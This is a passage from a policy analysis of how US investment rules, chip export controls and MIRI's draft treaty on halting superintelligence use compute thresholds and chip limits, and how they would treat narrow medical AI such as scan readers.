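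U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Rule* reserves the ban for activities that pose a "particularly acute" threat because they could significantly advance China's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities. That standard justifies having two tiers but does not determine a specific threshold. In its June 2024 proposal, Treasury offered 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ as possible thresholds for the general ban, and it later chose 10²⁵. A threshold of 10²⁶ would have matched the level at which a separate Biden order then required American developers to report their training runs, but it would probably have covered no Chinese model that existed at the time. A common argument for a lower biological threshold is that protein and DNA models need much less computation than chatbots to become capable of helping someone design a dangerous pathogen.

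Treasury received more than 40 comment letters on the proposal. Several commenters asked for clearer definitions, and others wanted the rule to be no more burdensome than necessary. One supported barring companies that threaten national security from US capital markets altogether. In response, Treasury revised parts of the rule, including its coverage of AI and its standard for what investors have to know.

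### Companies that adapt someone else's model

The rule defines an AI system as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set, or any application that runs even partly on such a system (reproduced in CustomsMobile, 2025). This definition excludes very little (a spam filter would qualify), so the rule's treatment of a system depends almost entirely on which tier it falls into.

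Under the rule, developing a system means working on it at any stage before serial production, including design and substantive modification. A company that trains its own model clearly counts as a developer. But the rule does not treat a company as a developer merely because it customizes or fine-tunes another firm's model for its own internal, non-commercial use, unless that use is a sensitive one such as surveillance. A Chinese hospital chain could therefore fine-tune a large model on its own scans without becoming a developer.

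A company that sells the fine-tuned scan reader cannot rely on that provision. Its investors have to judge whether the fine-tuning was a substantive modification and, if so, whether to count the computation that went into the original model. The wording seems to support counting it, because the definition of an AI system includes a product that runs on a large model. If that computation counts, a scan reader built on a frontier model would fall in the same tier as that model.

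The issue may already have come up. In spring 2025, Treasury reportedly contacted the venture firm Benchmark about its investment in the AI company Manus, according to Torres Trade Law's *Outbound Enforcement Has Started; Treasury Contacting U.S. Investors* (2025). Benchmark had led a $75 million funding round for Manus. Manus built its product, an agent that carries out tasks on a computer, on models that other companies had trained. Whether Benchmark had to report the investment could depend on whether building such a product counts as developing an AI system.

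### When a company will not disclose its training compute

An investor's duties under this rule generally depend on what it knew or should have known, whereas OFAC can penalize a bank for an honest mistake. An investor counts as knowing a fact if it has actual knowledge of it, is aware of a high probability that the fact is true, or could have learned it through "a reasonable and diligent inquiry". Such an inquiry normally means questioning the company, seeking assurances in the contract and checking public information.

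A company may still refuse to say how much computation it used. Treasury treats refusals and evasive answers as warning signs, though a refusal does not by itself make the deal illegal. If the investor stops asking, Treasury can hold it responsible for what a proper inquiry would have revealed.

The investor can also make its own estimate. A common approximation for language models is:

C ≈ 6ND

C is the training computation in FLOP. D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training run. N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) that the model uses to process each token. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process a token and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

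Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens would take about 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, just under the notification threshold. Training one with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take 6.3 × 10²⁴, which requires notification. With 400 billion parameters and the same number of tokens, it would take 3.6 × 10²⁵, which is in the banned tier. The general threshold for a ban is 100 times the one for notification, so an estimate that is off by a factor of two will usually still identify the right tier.

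This method works only if the investor can find out or reasonably guess N and D. Treasury does not publish a list of the companies covered. A venture fund putting $20 million into a company can pay lawyers and engineers to investigate, but a bank can't afford to do that for a hospital's $5,000 subscription. Under a halt regime, someone else would therefore have to estimate N and D and publish the results.

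### Exceptions and the national interest

Treasury excepts several kinds of investment that usually give the investor little influence. Americans may buy publicly traded shares, put up to $2 million into a pooled fund as a passive partner, or accept shares in a covered company as part of their pay. They may also buy out all of a company's Chinese owners if the company is no longer covered afterwards.

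The exception for public shares lets an American buy stock in a listed AI laboratory but not a private stake in a similar one. This makes sense if the main worry is that investors will bring laboratories expertise and contacts. It would make less sense in a halt regime, which would also be meant to cut off funding. Buying shares from another investor gives the laboratory no money directly, but demand for the shares makes it easier for the laboratory to raise money later.

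Treasury does not review deals case by case, so investors decide for themselves which tier applies. However, an investor can ask Treasury to exempt a deal from the ban or the notification requirement on national interest grounds. This works much like a specific license. A halt regime could offer a similar exemption to a hospital whose only source of a vital diagnostic tool is a frontier laboratory.

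### Three firms under the rule

Suppose a US venture fund wants to buy 10 percent of each of three private Chinese companies.

The first company makes medical imaging software. It trained a small model from scratch for a week on eight processors, each performing 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, for a total of about 4.8 × 10²⁰ operations. That is about 0.5% of the notification threshold, and reading scans is not one of the listed end uses, so the fund can invest without notifying Treasury. If the company later developed software to steer a biopsy robot, a new investment would require notification regardless of the model's size.

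The protein company trained a model with 100 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens of protein sequences. The same formula gives 6 × 10²³ FLOP, so the fund can invest but has to notify Treasury. With twice as much data, the total would be 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the deal would be illegal, although a chatbot trained with the same computation would only require notification. The company might avoid the lower threshold by adding enough scientific papers that protein sequences were no longer the "primary" data. The protein model is narrow AI with either amount of protein data, so Treasury evidently does not assume that narrow systems are safe.

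The third company is a general-model laboratory. If it trained the 400-billion-parameter model described above, the fund cannot invest in it. But some capable models fall below the threshold. The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 a week before the rule took effect, and it was one of the strongest openly available models at the time. DeepSeek reports that V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which implies about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the level for a ban. A halt regime would need a lower threshold or additional tests to stop such laboratories.

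### The first penalty

In July 2026 Treasury imposed its first penalty under the rule, fining a US company called Amidi $200,000. A Chinese fund that Amidi controlled had invested $92,478 in Noematrix, a Chinese robotics and AI company, in April 2025, and Amidi had not notified Treasury. The investment itself appears to have been legal, according to National Law Review's *Treasury Announces First Civil Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026). Treasury found the investment through its own monitoring of the market.

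Treasury did not say which test made the deal notifiable. *Treasury's First Outbound Investment Penalty* (2026), a law firm's analysis published by Legal 500, suggests it was the test for robot control. If so, the only public penalty so far did not involve the compute thresholds, and it remains unclear how Treasury would prove a company's training compute in a dispute.

Mondaq's *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under The Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026) gives $377,700 as the maximum penalty for a deal of that size, and the penalty imposed was more than half of that. A small investor might reasonably avoid Chinese AI companies altogether rather than risk missing a form. Treasury received about 100 notifications of semiconductor and AI investments in the program's first 21 months, according to its *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). That number alone does not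 show whether most investors complied, failed to report or stayed away.

### The COINS Act and the plan to drop the thresholds

In December 2025 Congress passed the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act, which gave the program its own basis in statute. According to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, revoking the program would now effectively need congressional approval. The act also directed Treasury to look for deals that investors fail to report, and extended the program to Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under the Maduro regime. In practice, China remains the main subject because the added countries are already under separate sanctions, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Treasury Department Releases Proposed Rule Significantly Expanding US Outbound Investment Restrictions* (2026). The act calls for new regulations by March 13, 2027, and the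 existing rule stays in force until they take effect.

Treasury proposed the regulations on October 22, 2026. They would ban covered investments in a company that develops any AI system, whatever its capability or purpose. They would also remove the AI compute thresholds, end-use tests and notification tier, according to Holland & Knight's *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026). The proposal calls AI "super intelligence" because a September 2026 executive order requires agencies to use that term, but the ban would cover a company that develops imaging AI as well as a laboratory that develops general models.

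A company that "enhances or extends the capability" of another firm's model would also count as a developer, which would probably settle a case like Manus. The exceptions for internal, non-commercial use and for publicly traded shares would remain. A new exception for deals of $50,000 or less would apply only to notifiable investments, so it would not help anyone investing in AI. Investors could ask Treasury whether a particular deal was illegal, but Treasury could decline to answer, and any answer would not be binding.

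Treasury's explanation is that "no single measure, benchmark, or threshold is currently sufficient to distinguish advanced models" and that end uses have become harder to isolate. Treasury has administered the thresholds for nearly two years, so its explanation deserves some weight, but it mainly concerns telling advanced models from slightly less advanced ones. If the imaging company trained its model from scratch, the model is so far below every threshold that even a poor measure would separate it from a frontier model.

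Treasury also has less to lose from a broad ban than a halt regime would. A US fund that cannot invest in a Chinese imaging company can put its money elsewhere, and American hospitals can still buy the software. Competition with China probably influenced the choice too. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) calls the prohibitions "uncharacteristically broad" for this administration and links them to that competition. Treasury could still keep the thresholds in some form, because it asked for alternatives that would serve the same goal, with comments due by December 7, 2026.

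## US licenses for exporting AI chips

A compute threshold can separate a small scan-reading model from a frontier model, but it can't separate the chips used to train them. The imaging company in the investment example trained its model on eight processors, and a frontier laboratory could add the same eight to the thousands it already has. A buyer can also switch a chip from weather forecasting to chatbot training in an afternoon, or resell it. This makes chips the hardest AI product to exempt from sanctions. Officials can limit how many chips a buyer gets, choose the buyers and restrict where the chips go, but they can't use these controls to determine what the chips will compute.

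The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that administers US export controls, has tried all three approaches since January 2025. Its rules are meant to slow AI development in China and a few other countries rather than to stop frontier AI everywhere, so American laboratories can buy as many chips as they can afford.

### The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its last week in office. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), the rule would have required a license to send advanced chips to any country, with exceptions for sales that BIS considered safe.

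One exception covered small quantities. A buyer outside the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, could receive a limited amount of computing power without a license. Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* gives the limit as 26.9 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which applied to each recipient and calendar year. TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with:

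TPP = speed × bit length

Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800 and the limit came to about 1,700 H100s a year. The limit applied to the total computing power a buyer could receive, unlike OFAC's cap on the speed of individual laptops for Iran.

The White House said at the time that most chip orders fell below the limit, especially those from universities, medical institutions and research organizations. A hospital could have bought a few dozen chips without explaining what they were for, and the seller would mainly have had to count them. But 1,700 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, could match the estimated training computation of DeepSeek-V3 in about eight weeks. A halt on frontier AI development would need a much lower limit and a way to catch buyers that order through several companies.

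Exports to 18 allies and partners also generally needed no license, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains. Elsewhere, large buyers could apply for approval as trusted data center operators, called "validated end users." National Law Review reports that BIS divided these into "universal" and "national" ones. A universal validated end user had to come from the United States or an allied country. With a single approval, it could build data centers in most of the world if it kept most of its computing power in the United States and allied countries. A national one needed approval for each country and faced a cap there. Like the UN aid exemption, this system gave permission by type of actor, but BIS itself would have examined each buyer's security, a process better suited to a cloud company with a compliance department than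 to a clinic.

The rule also controlled exports of model weights for the first time. It covered closed models (those with unpublished weights) trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A foreign hospital could have downloaded a scan reader without a license if a small firm had trained it from scratch. But if the firm had fine-tuned a closed model above the threshold, sending the weights abroad would probably have required a license. The hospital could have avoided this requirement by using the tool on the firm's servers, because the weights would not have been sent abroad.

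On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would withdraw the rule. Its *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argues that the requirements would have stifled American innovation. Chip companies and US partners and allies had protested, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Many friendly governments disliked being outside the group of 18.

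BIS formally removed the rule in November 2026, including the small-quantity exception, the trusted-buyer routes and the control on model weights. BIS had never enforced the rule, so there is no evidence of how many hospitals the small-quantity exception would have helped or how many smugglers would have exploited it.

### Selling H200 chips to China

Exporters need a license to send advanced chips to China, and until January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumed that it would refuse one. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200. JD Supra (2026) puts the ceiling at a total processing performance (TPP) of 21,000. The H200 has about the same TPP as the H100, since the main difference between them is memory. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin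 chips remain off limits.

The exporter applies for the license and has to certify, among other things, that:

- the sale will not reduce the production capacity available to American customers;
- its shipments to China and Macau will not exceed 50 percent of what it ships to US customers for domestic use;
- the Chinese buyer has adopted export compliance procedures, including checks on its own customers and safeguards on remote access;
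- an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the chips.

Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) and Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) describe these conditions. The policy applies only to exports from the United States. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) notes that shipments to China from other countries still face a presumption of denial. Because the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the H200, the chips must pass through the United States, which collects a 25 percent tariff on them.

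The supply certification and the volume cap protect American customers and do little to control how the chips are used in China. The buyer's compliance procedures matter more for end use, but they concern who gets access to the chips, so an approved buyer could follow them and still train a large general-purpose model. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is an approved buyer and develops such models. Allowing such training is consistent with US policy, which aims to keep China behind in AI rather than halt its development, but a halt regime could not allow it.

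Few chips reached mainland China in the policy's first months. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described deliveries as negligible in mid-July, even though more Chinese companies had obtained approval. The first deliveries to ByteDance and the internet company Tencent came in August, after Beijing issued its own import licenses. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

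By November, the US had approved 10 Chinese buyers, and several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s. About 600,000 more were in Hong Kong because the Chinese government, which wants Chinese companies to use domestic chips, had withheld approval for large-scale imports. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so the remaining obstacle was probably Chinese approval rather than US approval. These figures come from Reuters' reporting in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

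Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ended October 25, including the H200 and other products of the same generation. On November 17 it said that it had stopped shipping them, without explaining why. A halt regime could run into the same difficulty if it licensed scan readers for a sanctioned state and the state kept them out, either to protect its own firms or to avoid relying on a supplier that could cut it off.

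### Renting chips through the cloud

A Chinese company that can't buy an advanced chip may be able to rent one in Malaysia over the internet. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had long advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. In October 2023, BIS barred companies from sending advanced chips to other countries "for an entity" based in China, but according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the text did not expressly cover rentals. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* reports that the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimated in October 2026 that remote access supplied 24 percent of China's AI computing power.

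*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires a supplier to get a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. BIS set the threshold for "significant volume" at 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100s, and counts networked data centers together so that an operator can't split the work between sites. It decides on license applications case by case.

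The threshold lets small users rent chips without declaring a purpose, much as the small-quantity exception would have let them buy chips. A Chinese firm that runs a scan reader for hospitals would need far fewer than 750 H100s. But as worded, the threshold seems to apply to the total a data center provides to all such companies, so the firm could be affected if a large Chinese laboratory rents from the same provider. The threshold also leaves room for serious training, since 750 chips running at the speed assumed earlier could match DeepSeek-V3's training computation in a little over four months.

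Suppliers have to find out who the data center's customers are and who owns or controls them, and record the answers. If the data center can't or won't provide enough information, BIS will presume that the supplier knew of the prohibited use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). By contrast, Treasury treats a refusal to give an investor such information only as a warning sign.

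The rule also applies to chips already installed. A data center that starts renting more than the threshold to Chinese companies needs a license, even if it bought the chips lawfully for another purpose. One that was already doing so before the rule has 90 days to get one. A halt regime would also need to cover chips after they are sold, because a laboratory could end up using a clinic's chips years later.

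BIS may face a challenge to its authority over rentals. It had supported a separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers to regulate them. It now maintains that the 2023 rule already covered some rentals, a position that Morrison Foerster calls contestable. Companies that relied on the earlier advice could therefore be accused of past violations, which would discourage them from trusting informal advice about future permissions.

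The November rule added license requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt in these countries if the exporter files reports. Holland & Knight describes a further requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies.

### The exemption for recommender systems

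The November rule exempts one kind of narrow AI. No license is needed for computing power that a data center provides exclusively for "commercial recommender systems", such as those that suggest products in an online shop or videos in an app. BIS defines these as systems "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest commercial products, services or content. The user must submit an online report. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) describes the exemption as limited to non-generative systems.

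BIS says recommenders are exempt because they do not pose the same national security threat as other uses of the chips. That is plausible, but the same reasoning would apply at least as well to software that reads X-rays, which the exemption leaves out. Scale likely explains some of the difference, since recommenders for hundreds of millions of users can need thousands of chips, while a medical tool will usually stay below the threshold without an exemption.

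The definition avoids some of the trouble with licensing by function, because a system that also writes payroll code is not exclusively a recommender. But compliance is hard to verify, because a data center operator can see that a customer's chips are busy without knowing whether they are training a recommender or a chatbot, and the customer could switch between the two overnight. BIS would need access to the customer's software or activity logs to catch the switch, since an online report only records what the customer claims. The rule is only weeks old, so it is too early to say whether anyone will abuse the exemption.

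### Evidence of smuggling

Criminal cases put a lower bound on the amount of smuggling. In one of the largest to produce a conviction, a Texas businessman and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025. The Justice Department said they had used false shipping papers to export or try to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At roughly $30,000 a chip, that is about 5,000 chips. In November 2025, prosecutors in Florida charged four people with sending 400 older A100 chips to China through other Asian countries and trying to send more.

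A much larger case followed in March 2026, when prosecutors in New York charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two other people. The prosecutors alleged that a Southeast Asian company had bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers as an intermediary for customers in China, and that at least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. According to the indictment, the defendants used dummy servers to deceive inspectors. If the allegations are true, inspectors can't confirm that the chips are in a warehouse just by counting boxes.

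US authorities have also investigated Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of Nvidia, though an investigation is weaker evidence than a conviction. House Democrats have asked for records on how officials handled the case, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

Estimates of total smuggling are much higher than the quantities in the court cases, but very uncertain. In 2025, researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. They used public evidence, including press reports of individual deals, and had to allow for unreported deals. The range is too wide to show whether smuggling weakened the controls slightly or largely defeated them.

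Researchers have also looked for traces of banned chips in the models themselves. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models, suggesting that their developers trained them on Blackwell chips. The method is promising because it does not depend on shipping records. But it cannot distinguish a smuggled chip in China from a rented one in Malaysia, and it works only if the developer publishes the weights.

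### Officers and location checks

BIS relies on export control officers at US embassies to visit foreign buyers and confirm that controlled goods are where they should be. In 2025 it had only about a dozen of them, who handled all kinds of controlled goods, including chips. Mint reports that the US is now sending more, partly to police chip smuggling. Even a much larger staff could visit only a fraction of the world's data centers.

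If Congress passes it, the Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to choose and require a way to verify that exported chips have not gone to a prohibited destination. The options include site inspections, company statements and location signals from the chip. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the March 2026 text calls only for "periodic" inspections, which would give a buyer time to move chips before inspectors arrive. That seems right if the buyer can predict the date, but the department could make the visits unannounced.

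A location signal can work by timing. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a reply that only it can sign. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance:

d ≤ ct / 2

Here c is the speed of light and t is the time between sending the message and receiving the reply. If a reply reaches a server in Kuala Lumpur after 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,500 kilometers. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometers away, would need at least 25 milliseconds. Its owner could not speed the reply up, so the chip could not pass for one in Kuala Lumpur unless someone had copied its signing key.

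The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents US chip companies including Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. Even a perfect location check would show only where a chip is, so it could expose a clinic that sends its surplus chips to another country but not one that rents them to a laboratory over the internet.

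The bill was close to passing in early December. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to put it in the annual defense bill along with two others. One, the AI Overwatch Act, would give Congress more oversight of advanced chip exports. The other, the Match Act, would press US allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

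### Lost sales and foreign rivals

Opponents of tight licensing argue that it costs American companies sales and gives customers a reason to develop alternatives. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion article by a former congressman, compares the chip controls with a 1998 law he voted for, which put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising the fact. He sees a similar pattern in China, where Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. Sales abroad also pay for research at home, and customers who have built their software around a rival's chips are hard to win back.

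The Trump administration made a similar argument for the H200 policy. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in a bureau release that selling the chip under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

Supporters of controls reply that selling the most advanced chips would help a rival more than it would help the United States. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, says these chips "are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). Tencent's president said the November rule "sets everyone back in China", which is some evidence that the controls matter to Chinese developers, though he had an interest in seeing the rule relaxed.

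China's response to the H200 weakens the case for using chip sales to hold back rivals. When the US allowed the sales, China restricted the imports, so Huawei kept much of its market. Opponents of controls can answer that earlier US restrictions had already persuaded China not to depend on American chips. The shipment figures don't show whether those restrictions came before China's decision. They also don't measure chip performance, so they don't show how much of the gap Huawei has closed.

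The immediate cost to Nvidia is also disputed. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the remote access rule could cut Nvidia's data center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia expected no effect on its total revenue because other customers were waiting for its newest chips, but this reasoning holds only while demand exceeds supply.

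A large chipmaker outside a halt agreement could do more than take sales from its competitors. It could supply frontier laboratories without quantity limits or location checks, and the regime's own licenses would then mostly burden hospitals and other buyers who had no wish to train a frontier model. The regime would need the main chipmaking countries as members, whether it licensed each sale or, as some draft treaties propose, kept large numbers of chips in monitored clusters.

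## Draft treaties that exempt narrow AI

In November 2025, the research organization MIRI published a draft treaty that would put most of the world's AI chips under monitoring and cap the computation that anyone may use to train a model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that other countries would join. The halt on developing more capable AI would last until developers can build it safely, which might take decades. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for this. Their draft gives members considerable room to build and use narrow AI, but gives non-members much less.

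### Training thresholds and the 16-chip limit

The rules for a new model in a member state depend on how much computation its developer uses:

- Below 10²² FLOP, the developer needs no approval and faces no monitoring.
- From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer needs approval in advance, and inspectors may monitor the training.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal unless the coalition has authorized an exception.

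A lower ceiling of 10²³ FLOP applies to post-training, which is further training of a model after its first large run. Any new training of a model that existed before the agreement counts as post-training. The paper estimates that 50 to 100 existing models took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Many have published weights, so governments can't stop people from running them but can outlaw large modifications.

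The general ban starts at a tenth of the training computation at which the US Treasury bans investment in Chinese developers. DeepSeek-V3 used about three times the ban's threshold. The drafters would prefer to limit models by what they can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They set the threshold low partly because they expect better methods to make future models more capable with the same amount of computation.

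The imaging company in the investment example used about 4.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 5 percent of the level at which monitoring begins, so it could train its scan reader without notifying anyone.

Chips have a separate limit. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a facility that the coalition monitors. The authors chose 16 by working out how long such a cluster would take to reach each threshold:

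t = C / (n × r × u)

Here t is the time in seconds, C is the training computation, n is the number of chips, r is each chip's peak speed, and u is the share of that speed that training uses. The paper assumes that the developer trains with 8-bit numbers and achieves half the peak speed. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so 16 of them would perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ useful operations per second. The 16 chips would reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ FLOP in two years.

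A group with 16 unmonitored chips could therefore reach the monitored range in a week, but would need much longer to train a banned model. The limit is less effective at enforcing the post-training ceiling. At the same speed, the group could reach 10²³ FLOP in about 73 days and so illegally retrain a downloaded frontier model.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that many. A hospital with one eight-chip server would be under the limit, but a hospital with three in the same building would exceed it and might have to move them to a monitored data center. It would still own the chips and could use them remotely, which the paper compares to ordinary cloud computing.

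### What members could still build and run

Members could keep running existing models, including general ones such as the versions of ChatGPT available when the agreement takes effect. This permission is much broader than one for narrow AI. The draft focuses on training because inspectors can more easily tell whether chips are training a new model than whether an old model is doing dangerous research.

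They also judged that, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem capable of substantially advancing superintelligence just by being run, though models have improved a good deal since then. They say that once a model could cause a catastrophe or automate much of AI development, governments would have to control the use of models as well as training. The permission for existing general models would then probably cover less, and hospitals would depend more on permissions for narrow tools.

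Unlike the House bill in the United States, MIRI's draft would also let a company fine-tune an existing frontier model without approval, for example to read medical scans, if the fine-tuning took less than 10²² FLOP. The computation used to train the original model doesn't count toward this limit. Inside the coalition this seems reasonably safe, because the laboratory that made the original model could no longer train a more powerful successor. A laboratory outside the coalition still could, so applying the same rule to imports would let hospital fees fund frontier development.

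Article IV(4) lets the coalition's technical body make exceptions for larger models. These "carveouts" may cover safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that the body's director considers safe. A carveout could let a developer exceed 10²⁴ FLOP under oversight. It could also create a presumption of approval for training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.

The first model from the protein company in the investment example took 6 × 10²³ FLOP to train, so it would need approval. A model trained on twice as much data would be illegal without a carve-out. It might count as medical technology if the company used it to find drugs, but a similar model might help someone design a pathogen. Since Article IV(4) lists fields of use, the technical body would have to assess that risk before granting the carve-out.

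Under the draft, a developer that exceeds the limits without authorization is presumed to be trying to create superintelligence. A medical company that exceeded them by miscounting its computation would therefore start in the same legal position as a secret frontier laboratory.

### Approval by American and Chinese inspectors

A developer that wants to train a model in the monitored range has to give the technical body all its training code and data, along with an estimate of the computation. For a medical company the data might include patients' scans. Officials could examine these only under supervision, with a log of who looked at what, and inspectors could not take data away from the site.

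Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be at the site and approve the training in writing. This would apply in every member state, so a Brazilian company with a large diagnostic model would need consent from two foreign governments. The draft sets no deadline for their decision, so a project could wait indefinitely, like the contracts on hold in the Iraq program. A presumption of approval for medical AI would help, but an inspector could still delay a project by asking for more documents.

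The inspectors would also check that the developer uses only training techniques approved on the AI Technique Whitelist. A list of techniques should go out of date more slowly than a list of products, because thousands of products can use the same technique and the agreement is partly meant to slow the arrival of new techniques. The whitelist could still hold back a developer of narrow AI if its model is large enough to be monitored and it needs an unlisted technique, for example to process three-dimensional scans.

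Article VIII bans or controls research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, but it permits and encourages research on specific applications that does not advance "general cognitive capabilities". Its examples of permitted research include medical diagnostics, drug discovery, materials science and climate modeling. Researchers who are unsure where their work falls could ask a division of the technical body, which would have a representative from each member state.

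The permission is broad, but work on a narrow tool can produce methods that also apply to general AI. A team that found a way to train a scan reader with a tenth of the usual computation might also have found a way to train chatbots with less computation. Article IX provides for such accidental discoveries by requiring each member to set up a secure system for reporting and containing them. The team might then be free to sell its scan reader but not to publish how it trained the model.

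The definition of AI is also unsettled. It covers any computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning or learning, among other things. The paper concedes that this may be too broad and that it should not apply to obviously safe software such as spellcheck or image recognition. Many scan readers are image recognition systems, so a narrower definition might exempt them from the agreement entirely.

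### Who can change the rules

An Executive Council would govern the coalition by consensus, with the United States and China as its first members. The council would appoint the director of the technical body for a four-year term. Each council member could veto the body's decisions, including a carve-out. But a carve-out would not need a vote, so it could take effect even if the council was deadlocked on other matters.

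A companion draft on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* instead requires a two-thirds majority of the Executive Council for each carve-out (Article IV). That would make carve-outs harder to grant when members are distracted or quarreling. But if the council had many members and no vetoes, no single government could block a medical exception.

In MIRI's draft, the director could also change the computation thresholds, the chip limit or the boundaries of restricted research immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. This process is much faster than the Security Council's revision of its list for Iraq. But a training run that was legal when a company planned it in March could need approval by April. The draft has no rule for projects already under way when a threshold changes.

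The companion draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, describes many of its numbers as a best guess that experts and negotiators are expected to revise. MIRI repeated the November 2025 thresholds and the 16-chip limit in a summary dated May 2026, so it had apparently not changed them in the first six months.

### Chips and cloud access for non-members

Under Article VI, the technical body would presume that members may sell AI chips to each other but not to anyone outside the treaty. Unlike the US Diffusion Rule, the draft treaty has no exception for small quantities, so a clinic in a non-member state could not count on buying even one AI chip.

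Members would also need authorization to sell outsiders other chips made with a 28-nanometer or more advanced process. These include the main processors in most current phones and laptops. The draft doesn't specify whether selling a finished product, such as a CT scanner, counts as selling the chips inside it. If it does, a rule meant to stop frontier training could also delay sales of ordinary hospital equipment.

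The draft treaty would still let outsiders rent AI chips in member states over the internet, because the coalition would monitor those chips for prohibited training. A clinic outside the coalition could not buy the chips to run scan-reading software itself, but it could use software running on a member's servers. The recent US rule on remote access relies mainly on a limit on computing power rather than on monitoring.

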